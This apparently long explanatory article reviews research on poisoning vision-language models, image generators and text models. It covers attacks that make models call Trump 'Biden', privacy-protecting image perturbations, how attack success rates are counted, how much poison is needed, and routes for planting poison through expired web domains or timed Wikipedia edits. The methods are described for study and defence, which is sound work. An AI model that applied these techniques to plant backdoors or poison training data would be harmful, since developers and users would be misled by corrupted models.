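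These rates are untargeted, so a blurred image in response to "cat" counts as much as a statue, though the researchers note that the pictures often did show the attacker's concept. The researchers also used only pictures that the captioning model had already misdescribed, so a real attacker would have to post more than 125 to get that many false captions. Together, 25 attacks with 125 samples each make up a quarter of the training set, which a developer might notice. Such a large share doesn't seem to have been necessary, though. When the researchers trained an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, poison made up roughly 2.5% of the data and the rate was 97%.

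For comparison, the researchers left the pictures unaltered and changed the captions instead. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, this dirty-label poison did somewhat worse than AMP, at 85%. On the two larger generators, the two methods performed almost equally. The researchers suggest that the altered pixels affect the smaller model more strongly because it makes larger errors on altered pictures than on unaltered ones. AMP's main attraction for an attacker is surely that it doesn't require control of the captions.

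### Attacks on Microsoft's and Google's captioning services

These results assumed that the attacker had a copy of the captioning model's encoder. When the attacker had to guess the encoder, fewer than 1% of the pictures made with the basic attack fooled a model other than the one they were made for. The researchers then optimised each picture against eight public encoders at once, using a search method designed to find changes that also work on other models. Success rose to 73% on LLaVA and 81% on BLIP-3, but only 19% on CogVLM, whose encoder is newer and differs more from the public ones.

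They also tried the pictures on two commercial services, as an attacker might before posting them.

| Captioning service | Altered pictures with the false caption | Generated pictures that failed to show the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure AI | 42% | 82% |
| Google Vertex AI | 45% | 73% |

The right-hand column shows what happened when the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the pictures that had worked, paired with the services' own captions. Checking a picture took about five queries, and the services charged $0.60 and $1.50 per thousand captions, so finding pictures that work costs very little. The researchers reported the problem to both companies, and Microsoft replied that it had no security impact.

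The jump from under 1% to more than 40% suggests that the poisons from Shadowcast and from Jian and Yang would also transfer better if the attacker made them with several substitute models. But the search method changed along with the number of encoders, so the extra encoders may not explain the whole jump. Zhang and colleagues also used several encoders, and got Grok and Qwen to name a chosen celebrity at similar rates.

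AMP's results don't directly show that it would also make a vision-language model misidentify things. Suppose a developer trains such a model on the altered statue with the caption "a cat", and the model's encoder has the same weakness as the captioning model's. The language model then receives a cat's features with a cat's name. That pair is correct, so training on it wouldn't teach the model to misidentify anything. In the two-number example from Shadowcast, this would be like training the model on features close to (1, 0) with the name "Trump".

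The pair poisons only a model that represents the picture as a statue. Image generators evidently do, since the attack worked. A vision-language model with a sufficiently different encoder might also do so, and would then learn to call statues cats, much as in the early attacks on CLIP. The AMP experiments did not test such a model.

This method also suits objects better than faces. Swapping two politicians is harder because captioning models often leave names out, as Xu and colleagues found when they needed captions about Biden. A captioning model that refuses to identify people would never write the false name.

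### Private photographs that teach a model nothing

People who post their own pictures can use the same technique to protect themselves. *DP²-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) addresses an attack in which someone collects a private person's photographs from social media, writes descriptions that include her name, fine-tunes an open vision-language model on both, and puts the model online. Anyone who uploads another picture of her can then find out who she is, and perhaps who her husband is or which car she owns.

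The researchers collected about 25 photographs of each of ten people, set some aside for testing and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on the rest, together with some synthetic pictures of the same people. When given the vague request "Describe this image in detail", the fine-tuned model revealed the person's identity, or a detail tied to it, for 94% of the test pictures. More pointed questions raised the rate to 95%.

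The proposed defence is to alter every photograph before posting it, by at most 8 brightness steps. Unlike Shadowcast, DP²-VL does not imitate a second person. It sends each picture towards the opposite of its own features, that is, the same list of numbers with every sign reversed. With the settings in the main experiments, the search tries to reduce

L = exp(10c) − log[(c′ + 1)/2 + ξ].

Here c is the cosine similarity between the altered picture's features and the original ones, c′ is the similarity to the reversed features, and ξ is a tiny number that keeps the logarithm finite. The program measures the features after the connector, in the form that the language model receives. For an unaltered picture, c is 1 and the first term is about 22,000. Once the features are at right angles to the original ones, c is 0 and the first term has dropped to 1. From about there on, the second term has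 most of the effect and keeps moving the features towards the reversed ones. At each of the 1,000 steps, the program also randomly blurs, crops or otherwise changes the picture, so that the protection doesn't depend on exact pixels.

Every protected photograph moves away from its original position in feature space, so the set ends up in a region that ordinary photographs don't occupy. The model can still learn the woman's name, but it associates the name with that region. When a stranger later uploads an ordinary picture of her, its features fall outside the region, so the model doesn't return her name.

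The protection depends heavily on how many of the photographs have it.

| Share of training photographs protected | Identity revealed, vague requests | Identity revealed, pointed questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| 20% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| 40% | 83.6% | 85.1% |
| 60% | 58.6% | 76.0% |
| 80% | 50.7% | 66.5% |
| 100% | 2.1% | 7.2% |

Protecting all of a person's photographs nearly eliminates the problem, but most of the benefit comes only when the last fifth are protected. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which is serious in practice because few people control every picture of themselves. Friends, employers and newspapers also post them.

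The person who collects the pictures can also try to clean them first, but three methods all left the identity rate for vague requests far below its original 94%. Strong JPEG compression raised the rate from 2.1% to 24.4%, and DiffPure, which uses an image generator to redraw a picture without the hidden changes, raised it to 28.2%. Heavy blurring raised it to 32.4%, though some of that may not be recognition, because the model tended to repeat what it had memorised whatever picture it was given.

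The defence worked about as well on Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2, with identity rates of 3.1% and 5.2% for vague requests. But Miao and colleagues made a new set of protected photographs for each model, using that model's own encoder and connector. People who post holiday pictures can't know which model someone will train on them, so they would need changes that work across models. The pictures made with several encoders do this to some extent, but Miao and colleagues did not test whether their protected photographs do.

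DP²-VL is data poisoning in the technical sense, but its aim is much more modest than Shadowcast's. The poisoner is the photographs' owner, and the text comes from the person she wants to thwart. She also has no destination concept, so she succeeds if the model answers "a woman on a beach", refuses, or gives some other name. An attacker who wants Trump called "Biden" succeeds only if the model gives that name. He has to move his pictures close to Trump's features, not just away from their original ones.

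The unprotected results matter for that attacker as well. Each person had only about 25 photographs, so a fifth of the training share is at most five. That many clean photographs, perhaps with some help from the synthetic pictures, were enough for the model to reveal the person's identity in about half of the tests. If models learn faces from so few examples, a handful of correctly named photographs of Trump in the clean data might undo much of the effect of Shadowcast's poison, though Xu and colleagues did not try adding any.

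## How attack success is counted

Xu and colleagues counted Shadowcast as successful when the model's answer named Joe Biden and did not name Donald Trump. Jian and Yang used a language model to check whether the answer identified the man as Biden. Zhang and colleagues reported two rates for each model, one of which also counts answers that give no name. All three groups call the result an attack success rate, but the same 200 answers can give a rate of 75% under one rule and 85% under another.

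### A rule that searches for two names

The rule for Shadowcast's label swaps gives each answer a the score

s(a) = 1 if a contains D and does not contain O, and 0 otherwise,

where D is the name of the destination concept and O the name of the original concept. The attack success rate over n test photographs is the average score,

ASR = [s(a₁) + … + s(aₙ)] / n.

When D is "Joe Biden" and O is "Donald Trump", a short program can score thousands of answers, and anyone who reruns it will get the same result. It handles typical answers well, since most published answers contain a name in the first few words.

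Less typical answers are harder to count. The table applies the rule to some invented answers about a photograph of Trump. The last column follows the instructions that Jian and Yang gave their judge, GPT-6-luna. They told it to reply "yes" if the answer clearly gives the main person the name the attacker chose, "no" if it clearly gives a different name, and "unclear" if the answer is a refusal, is hedged or mentions the chosen name only as background.

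| Answer | String rule | Judge's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| "This is Joe Biden." | Success | Yes |
| "This is Joe Biden, who defeated Donald Trump in 2020." | Failure | Yes |
| "This is the 46th president of the United States." | Failure | Probably yes |
| "This is a man in a suit." | Failure | Unclear |
| "I can't identify people in pictures." | Failure | Unclear |
| "This is not Joe Biden." | Success | No or unclear |
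| "He looks a bit like Joe Biden, but I'm not certain." | Success | Unclear |

The string rule makes mistakes in both directions. It doesn't count a wrong identification if the answer also mentions Trump or describes Biden only by his office, and it does count an answer denying that the person is Biden. Answers that mention both men are more likely when a model adds biographical details, as Qwen3-VL did when it called Trump "the 46th President of the United States" and a former vice president. That answer counted as a success, but it would have counted as a failure if the model had added a sentence about the 2020 election that mentioned Trump.

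Colours are harder to search for than names. An answer about a red car under a blue sky contains the word "blue", so Jian and Yang told their judge to consider only the main body of the car or, for traffic lights, only the main light that was on.

### One set of answers, several success rates

Suppose a poisoned model is asked "Who is this person?" about each of 200 photographs of Trump. Of its answers, 150 name only Biden, 20 name only Trump, 10 name both, 10 describe the man without naming him, and 10 are refusals.

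| Rule | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Names Biden and not Trump | 150 / 200 | 75.0% |
| The same, with refusals left out | 150 / 190 | 78.9% |
| Identifies the man as Biden, if all 10 answers with both names do so | 160 / 200 | 80.0% |
| Fails to name Trump | 170 / 200 | 85.0% |

None of these is wrong, but they measure different things. The 75% or the 80% is the figure to use for how often users will read that Trump is Biden. Leaving out refusals better shows what the model has learned about the two faces. The 85% measures how often the model fails to identify Trump, including in any photographs where a clean model would also have failed.

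Zhang and colleagues' untargeted rate counts refusals as successful attacks, so they were right to leave out the models that refuse to name people. A model that always refuses would score 0% on their targeted measure and 100% on the untargeted one, even if the altered pictures had no effect on it. Refusals can also hide a successful attack, as may have happened with InternVL3.5-8B.

Researchers can also exclude pictures that the model gets wrong for unrelated reasons. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) counts only inputs that the poisoned model classifies correctly before the trigger is added. This check is impossible for an attack without a trigger, but a researcher could instead count only the photographs that a clean model identifies correctly. If the clean model had recognised Trump in 180 of the 200 photographs, including all 150 that the poisoned model called "Biden",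 the success rate would be 150/180, or 83.3%.

Definitions can differ within one paper. In one part of *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025), the attack success rate is the share of answers that contain the attacker's text. In another, it is the share of chosen concepts that the clean model mentioned but the attacked model leaves out. By the second definition, "a man in a suit" would be a success if the clean model had said "Trump".

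### Answers, photographs and models

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and researchers must measure those quantities accurately. The paper's main example is the jailbreak, an attempt to make a chatbot break its own rules, but the argument applies to any success rate.

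In one published comparison, a new method generated 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising one, while the other method generated only one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The reported success rates, 89% for the new method and 31% for the other, therefore don't show which method was better.

The same choice affects the success rates of attacks on pictures. Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of famous historical events so that models would call them fake, then asked each of six models about each photograph five times. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the false answer in 37.5% of its replies. But for seven of the eight photographs, every model gave the false answer at least once. If one false reply per photograph counted as a success, Claude's rate would be at least 87.5%.

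Poisoning experiments also differ in what they count. The 40% that Carlini and Terzis reported for CLIP is a share of trained models, while Xu and colleagues' 95% is a share of photographs. An average success rate of 40% for a class-wide attack could mean that every poisoned model misnames 40% of the photographs, or that 40% of the models misname all of them and the rest misname none. In the second case, the attack would be much worse for the developers of the affected models, and the other developers would never notice it.

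### Software judges and human raters

Searching for a name doesn't work when the attacker wants the model to make a claim, because a model can say that a hamburger is good for you without using the words "healthy food". For their persuasion attacks, Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo read each question and answer and judge whether the answer expressed the attacker's claim. Human raters checked 270 answers for each of the two persuasion tasks and agreed with GPT-3.5-turbo's judgments 99% of the time. The researchers reported no such check of the string search used in the Trump and warning-light attacks.

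Jian and Yang scored answers from Qwen3-VL-2B in three ways, with a string rule, the language-model judge and human raters.

| Measure | String rule | Language-model judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump called Biden | 79.5% | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| Red car called blue | 66.0% | 66.5% | 67.0% |
| Red light called green | 97.0% | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| Biden named correctly | 84.5% | 86.0% | 83.5% |
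| Blue car named correctly | 97.5% | 97.8% | 95.5% |
| Green light named correctly | 95.5% | 97.2% | 96.0% |

On the Trump–Biden swap, the methods differ by 0.3 points, or less than one photograph in 200. Evidently, the hard cases either were rare or cancelled each other out. The largest gap between the judge and the raters is 2.5 points, and the judge gave the higher figure in five of the six rows.

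This is good evidence that the 79.8% is about right, but the human raters were the researchers themselves, who knew what the attack was meant to do. They also published only totals, and the judge's total would match theirs even if it had wrongly accepted ten answers and wrongly rejected ten others.

The check also covered only one model. The same judge scored the InternVL models, which often refuse to identify people, and a judge that copes well with "This is Joe Biden" may cope less well with a half-refusal. Chouldechova and colleagues show how such differences distort a comparison. If the true success rate is α, the rate that a judge reports will on average be

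tα + f(1 − α),

where t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes.

In one example, an attack succeeds half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from both. Yet it reports a success rate of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. This happens if, for instance, the judge counts 76% of successes and 16% of failures as successes on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second. The reported rate is higher for the second system because more of the judge's mistakes there are failures counted as successes.

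A researcher who knows t and f can work backwards to the true rate:

α = (reported rate − f) / (t − f).

A judge that recognised 95% of successes and counted 2% of failures as successes would turn a true rate of 83.7% into a reported 79.8%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting for the judge's errors by estimating both rates from answers that people have also labelled. The margin of error then has to account for sampling error in both the labelled answers and the test answers.

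*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge's error rates are the same for every model, and points out that even a small remaining bias can put the wrong competitor ahead in a near-tie. Jian and Yang's comparison of their hidden attack with openly swapped preferences is a near-tie, with rates of 98.0% and 98.5% for red lights. The judge and the human raters differed by five times that gap on the hidden attack alone.

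### What to compare a success rate with

Even a perfectly scored success rate should be compared with the clean model's rate, because a clean model may already give the attacker's answer. Clean LLaVA-1.5 did so for about half of the pictures in Shadowcast's video-game test. If poisoning raised such a rate from 50% to 90%, it would have changed 40% of all answers, or 80% of those the clean model got right, assuming that none changed in the other direction. The comparison hardly matters for Trump and Biden, since Qwen3-VL-2B never confused them after clean training.

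To find out which part of the poison caused the errors, researchers also need to train a model on the same image-text pairs with unaltered pictures, a control that was missing from Shadowcast. It also helps to test random noise of the same strength, to see whether any slight damage to the pictures would have had the same effect.

Such a control also helps in judging side effects. InternVL3.5-8B named 20.0% of green traffic lights correctly before preference tuning and 67.5% after tuning on data that included the poison. With unaltered pictures in the same pairs, the figure after tuning was 64.5%, so nearly all of the gain came from ordinary training rather than the poison.

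Clean accuracy on the destination concept is normally used to check that the attack has not broken anything, but a rise also deserves attention. When Jian and Yang openly swapped the preferences for traffic lights, their poison consisted of pictures of red lights with "green" marked as the better answer. The model's accuracy on green lights rose from 90.2% to 97.2%, even though the poison contained no pictures of them. The most likely explanation is that the model had started to answer "green" more often for any traffic light. Training on correct examples of green lights with random noise raised the accuracy only to 92.0%.

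In the car task, by contrast, correct examples with random noise raised accuracy on blue cars from 90.0% to 97.5%, while the open swap raised it only to 91.8%. Most of that improvement probably came from training on more correctly labeled blue cars.

Neither Trump–Biden study tests other people or things, so neither shows how far the error spreads. A researcher could measure this by counting how often the clean and poisoned models say "Biden" for other politicians and for unknown men in suits. For traffic lights, the obvious test is a yellow light, because a model that calls it green is dangerous whether or not the attacker intended that.

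All of these tests need pictures the model has not trained on. Jian and Yang kept their test photographs separate from those used to make the poison, and removed any picture in either set that also appeared in the clean training data.

### How far chance could move the figure

Two hundred photographs are only a sample of all the photographs of Trump that users might upload. If a model misnames 190 of them, the observed rate p is 0.95, and the textbook 95% interval is

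p ± 1.96 √[p(1 − p)/n],

which gives 92.0% to 98.0%. This formula is unreliable close to 0% or 100%. A better one, the Wilson interval, gives about 91% to 97%. So a test of this size can show that an attack nearly always works, but can't distinguish a true rate of 92% from one of 96%.

The uncertainty is larger in the middle of the scale. For Jian and Yang's 79.8%, 200 photographs give an interval of about 74% to 85%. The researchers averaged three runs, but testing the same 200 photographs three times is not equivalent to testing 600 different ones. If the photographs happen to be unusually easy to confuse, all three runs are affected.

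The same problem is more serious in the celebrity test by Zhang and colleagues. Their 90 pictures came from ten people, each altered nine times. If Jackie Chan's photograph was hard to alter convincingly, that affected nine results, so the true margin of error is wider than it would be for 90 independent pictures.

An attack's success rate can also vary between training runs on the same data. Each run depends on a random seed, a number that determines such things as the starting values of new weights and the order of the examples, so changing the seed produces a slightly different model. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured this variation for four trigger backdoors in image classifiers, training each with five seeds. For three of the attacks, the success rate varied by less than half a percentage point. For the fourth, WaNet, whose trigger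 is a slight warping of the picture, it ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%.

More test photographs would not have revealed this, because they only make the figure for one model more precise and leave the other four unknown. A researcher who had trained WaNet once could have reported either an almost perfect attack or a mediocre one, with a narrow interval around the figure.

It isn't clear whether poison in vision-language models behaves like WaNet or like the three stable attacks. For red lights called green, the standard deviation across Jian and Yang's three runs was only 0.4 points. They had the model always choose the most likely next token, so its answers involved no random sampling, and the variation presumably comes from training. This small spread is reassuring for an attack that works 98% of the time, but an attack that succeeds about half the time has more room to vary, and three runs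 are few. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends that researchers state which kind of randomness their intervals cover, but poisoning papers often leave this unclear.

### Why ordinary benchmarks miss the error

The poisoned models in these studies scored about as well as clean ones on VizWiz and GQA. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) sets out the simple arithmetic behind this for a model that recognises vehicles by sound.

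The overall accuracy of a model is the average of its accuracy on each class, weighted by the class's share of the test:

overall accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_K a_K,

where w is a class's share of the test data and a is the accuracy on that class. If an attack changes only the accuracy on class k, from a_k to a′_k, the overall figure falls by

w_k(a_k − a′_k) ≤ w_k.

The fall can't exceed the share of the attacked class, even if the model gets every example of it wrong.

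Dahme used about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84% of them and trucks under 3%. Relabeling 48 truck recordings (0.5% of the data) as "car" was enough for the model to classify an average of 95.7% of new truck recordings as cars across three training runs (95% interval 88.4% to 100%). Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

That last figure is a little better than expected. If the clean model had recognised nearly all the trucks, failing to recognise them should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. Dahme reports that the clean model almost never called a truck a car, so it may have confused many trucks with buses or trams, or the poisoned model may have improved on another class. We can't tell without clean accuracies for each class. The small number of trucks also helped the attack, since the 48 flipped labels were about a quarter of the trucks in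 the training set.

Dahme defines the share on the training data, but the limit depends on the share in the test data, which can differ a lot if the test set is balanced. Dahme also describes the limit as independent of the attack method, but it holds only if other classes keep their accuracy. A poisoned model that also misclassified buses as cars could lose more accuracy than the limit allows.

The attacked class usually makes up a far smaller share of a vision-language model's test than trucks did in Dahme's test. If five questions out of 10,000 concerned Trump, getting all five wrong would lower the score by 0.05 points. Xu and colleagues' clean model varied by 0.15 to 0.17 points between runs, so even getting every Trump question wrong would be hard to distinguish from normal variation unless Trump appeared in at least roughly one question in 600. An unchanged score on VizWiz or GQA is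 evidence that the attack left the model's general abilities intact, but it doesn't show whether the model is safe to use.

Dahme suggests checking each class separately, for example in a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often the model gives each answer for each true class. In a classifier with six kinds of vehicle, a truck row full of "car" answers is easy to spot. But a model that answers in free text has no fixed list of classes, so its developer would have to think of testing Trump and every other person, warning light and road sign that an attacker might have chosen.

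### A confident tone and a high probability

Researchers often call a poisoned or deceived model's wrong answers "confident". This can mean that the answers sound certain or that the model was likely to give them, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

Suppose a model has written "This is" and gives "Joe" a probability of 51% and "Donald" 49% as the next token. If it always picks the most likely token, the user reads "This is Joe Biden", just as they would if the probability of "Joe" had been 99%.

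The success rate also depends on how the model chooses each token. If the model gave the wrong name a 51% probability for all 200 photographs, the attack would have a 100% success rate in a test where the model always wrote the most likely token. Many chatbots instead draw each token at random according to its probability. A chatbot with the same weights would then name Trump correctly about half the time, and a user who asked twice would often get two different answers.

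Zhang and colleagues use "confident" to describe the tone of the answers, but for the celebrities they measured only which name the model gave. For the persuasion attacks, Xu and colleagues asked human raters to score answers from 1 to 5 for coherence (logical flow and consistency) and for relevance to the picture. The raters had to judge coherence without looking at the picture and ignore whether the claim was true. A hesitant answer can be coherent, so the coherence score doesn't measure confidence either.

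Jian and Yang come closer on both counts, though indirectly. They instructed their judge to classify uncertain answers as "unclear", so their success rate should include few hedged identifications. They also measured probability through the preference margin, but this covers whole descriptions, including suits, ties and microphones, so it doesn't isolate the model's choice between "Joe" and "Donald".

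Zhang and colleagues do report numerical confidence in another experiment, on two commercial filters for explicit images that return a score with each verdict. The filters flagged ten explicit pictures as pornographic, with average scores of 99.5% and 98.4%. After the researchers altered the pictures to resemble toys in feature space, the filters classed them as harmless, with average scores of 91.8% and 90.7%. Because these wrong verdicts also had high scores, a rule that sent only low-scoring pictures to a human reviewer would have let most of them through.

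## How much poison is needed and how it could get in

Researchers have flipped names with anywhere from three poison samples to more than a thousand, at poison rates from 0.0001% to 5%. Carlini and Terzis used the smallest amount of poison, to make CLIP misidentify a single photograph. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues attacked single photographs in a much larger collection, LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million captioned web pictures.

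| Attack | Poison samples | Clean samples | Poison rate | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph, CLIP on Conceptual Captions | 3 | 3 million | 0.0001% | 30 |
| One photograph, CLIP on LAION-400M | 1,000 | 400 million | 0.00025% | 32 |
| Aeroplanes found as sheep, CLIP on Flickr-PASCAL | 125 | about 150,000 | 0.08% | 10 |
| Trump as Biden, LLaVA-1.5 (Shadowcast) | 50 | 3,500 | 1.4% | 1 |
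| Trump as Biden, Qwen3-VL-2B (DPOison-VL) | about 246 | 12,283 | 2% | 2 |

The first attack's poisoning rate is more than ten thousand times lower than Shadowcast's. But CLIP's training went through the data 30 times, so it used the three poisoned samples 90 times, while LLaVA-1.5's training used each of Shadowcast's fifty once. Repeating three samples probably teaches a model less than 90 different samples would, but the two doses are still closer than the two rates.

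The attacks also had different aims. The two on single photographs only had to make the model misidentify that one photograph, while the other three had to work on pictures the model had never seen. The figures are also not minimum doses. Carlini and colleagues reported no test on LAION-400M with fewer than 1,000 poisoned samples per photograph, and they ran twenty attacks in a single training run to save money. Ten of these tried to give a photograph a wrong class, and six succeeded.

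The amount of poison needed also depends on the clean data, because correctly named photographs of Trump work against the poison. The two Trump–Biden experiments provide little evidence about this effect, partly because their clean data overlaps. Jian and Yang took 3,439 of their clean examples from the tuning data of MiniGPT-4, an open vision-language model, and Xu and colleagues took their 3,500 from the same source. Neither experiment shows how much poison an attacker would need against a dataset with hundreds of correctly named photographs of Trump.

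### Does the number matter, or the share?

Large datasets are hard to poison if an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, but they are easier to poison than small ones if he needs a fixed number of samples, because they offer more places to hide the same few samples.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), most of them from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested data poisoning on text-only models. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest had over 20 times as much training data as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poison documents into this data. Each document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained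 models with half and double the clean data. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger when their training text included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the attack worked just as well when the poisoned share was less than a twentieth as large.

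Souly and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open text model, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The formula they fitted to the results is

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k),

where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poison samples. According to this formula, an attacker facing a dataset a hundred times larger needs only three or four more samples for the same success rate. The researchers warn that other formulas might fit about as well.

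The number of poison samples an attack needs depends on how the developer trains the model. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, 20 poison samples were enough for a success rate above 80% at the highest learning rate they tried, while the lowest rate required 90.

### Why the text result may not apply to Trump and Biden

All these experiments used trigger backdoors, which probably matters a great deal. Ordinary training text doesn't contain the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't directly contradict the poison. The Llama experiment included examples of the model refusing harmful requests that lacked the trigger, but the researchers always used the same number of these as poison samples. They enlarged the dataset only with harmless requests.

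As the dataset grows, an attack without a trigger has to overcome more correctly named photographs of Trump, which weaken the poison's effect. Unrelated pictures don't change that effect, however many there are. Suppose one clean pair in 10,000 is a correctly named photograph of Trump. A set of 3,500 pairs probably contains none, a set of a million contains about 100, and one the size of LAION-400M contains about 40,000. If each cancelled one poison sample, the attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the dataset rather than a fixed number of pairs. The cancellation would be less exact in real training, because examples the model has already learned change it less, but a larger dataset should still require more poison.

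Jian and Yang's theorem states the attacker's requirement as a poison rate, but for a fixed number of training steps, so it doesn't establish that the share of poisoned data is what matters. A developer who doubles the dataset but still makes two passes over it takes twice as many steps. If the extra data has no bearing on Trump, the additional steps roughly make up for the lower poison rate.

Some evidence comes from models that learn from pictures, though again mostly from attacks that use a trigger. Carlini and Terzis planted pictures with a checkerboard patch in CLIP datasets of different sizes. A fixed number of these pictures kept its full effect as the dataset grew only if the number was large enough. With 300, the backdoor was equally strong with 50,000 clean pairs and with 3 million. With 75, it stayed strong up to about a million pairs and weakened at two and three million.

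The results of their triggerless attack don't support the fixed-number theory. The attack succeeded half as often on the larger dataset, even with five times as many samples. But the two datasets came from different sources, so this is weak evidence either way.

Neither Trump–Biden study shows whether attacks on models that answer in words depend on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data. Each study kept its clean set the same size, so adding poison raised both. A proper test would keep the fifty Biden photographs and enlarge the clean set a hundredfold, once with unrelated pictures and once with enough correctly named photographs of Trump to keep their proportion constant. The text experiments can't replace the second version of this test.

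### Ten examples in a thousand

Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) studied a text attack in *PoisonForge* that is closer to Shadowcast because it needs no special trigger phrase. The attacker wants a model to insert a certain word, such as "Guatemala" or "1997", whenever a user asks for a particular kind of text, such as a poem. The researchers added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned twelve open models on the combined data for six passes.

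With the most effective version of the attack on each model, eleven of the twelve models used the word in more than 70% of their new poems. The average over all versions was 38.8%, which is a better guide to what an attacker could expect without first trying many variants. The clean examples covered twenty other tasks and included no ordinary poems written for the same kind of request, so here too no clean examples directly counteracted the poison. Sun and colleagues kept the poisoning rate at 1% in nearly all their tests, so their results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data either.

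The content of the examples made a large difference. When the attacker wanted one fixed word, mentioning it five times in each example raised the average success rate from 26.0% to 57.7%. A caption that repeats "Joe Biden" might likewise do more damage than one that names him once, although a reader would find it odd. The attack was weaker with longer texts: with a single mention, the success rate fell from 33.7% for 100-word texts to 11.4% for 1,000-word texts.

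The training method mattered even more. The attack succeeded 43.1% of the time on average when the researchers used LoRA, but only 4.7% when they trained all the weights. Both Trump–Biden experiments used LoRA, while the *BackdoorVLM* benchmark, in which Shadowcast failed completely, did not. This makes the training method a more plausible explanation for that failure. However, Sun and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times lower when they trained all the weights, and Souly and colleagues found that a lower rate requires more poison. The difference in learning rate may therefore explain part of the gap.

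### Buying old web addresses

The experiments start with the poison already in the training set. Carlini and colleagues examined how an attacker could get it there and found that doing so was often cheap for web datasets.

Many large picture datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years after someone compiled the list. By then, some of the domain names have expired. An attacker can buy one and serve any picture from the old address. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60.

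New datasets have the same weakness. COYO-700M, a similar list, took nearly a year to compile, and some of the domains hosting its pictures expired in that time. On the day it was released, an attacker could have bought the domains for 0.1% of its pictures for $1,000. The researchers bought several expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

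The attacker can't change the captions with this method, but he can choose which ones to exploit. To make a model call Trump "Biden", he would look for captions about Biden at addresses for sale and put photographs of Trump there. The LAION-400M experiment worked this way. For the class "apple", the researchers found 1,000 captions containing the word at addresses they could have bought, then replaced those captions' pictures with one unrelated photograph in their own copy of the dataset. An attacker who wanted the pairs to pass inspection could serve altered photographs of Biden instead.

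Three of the ten datasets consist of faces labelled with names, usually of celebrities. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.61% of one of them, FaceScrub, which is roughly 600 pictures. But these pictures would be spread over many people, so the attacker might get only a few of the person he wanted.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the datasets' maintainers, six large collections, including LAION-400M, began publishing a hash for each picture. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download program. But the check is optional, and three datasets released after the first version of their paper had no hashes.

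Developers have a reason to skip the hash check, because it would make them discard nearly two-thirds of the available pictures in the original Conceptual Captions. Of its 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original files. Most of the mismatched pictures had presumably just been resized or compressed again. Checking hashes also can't catch a poisoned picture that was already online when the maintainers compiled the list.

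### Editing Wikipedia at the right minute

Developers train models on copies of the whole of Wikipedia, not on the live site. At the time of the study, Wikipedia made these copies on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers usually remove false edits quickly, but if an edit is online when the copying program reaches the article, it stays in that copy even if a volunteer removes it from the site a minute later.

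The program went through the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. About a third of the corrections they studied took longer than an hour. They estimated from this that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages the median was 8.2%, partly because the program's timing is easier to predict for smaller encyclopedias. The researchers made no edits, and they note that Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried this on a large scale.

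An attacker targeting one politician would need to edit only a few Wikipedia articles. But such edits mainly affect text, and a few changed captions would have little effect in a dataset of millions of pictures. They would matter more in a small dataset built from Wikipedia's pages about public figures.

### Why small datasets are harder to reach

Fifty samples are enough to poison a tuning set of 3,500, but the attacker has to get them into that set. Suppose he has spent his $60 and controls 0.01% of LAION-400M. A developer who picks 3,500 pictures from it at random will pick an average of 0.35 of his. He would have to control more than 5 million pictures to expect fifty in the set. His chances improve if the developer is looking for photographs of politicians, but scattering pictures across the web is still a poor way to reach a small, curated dataset.

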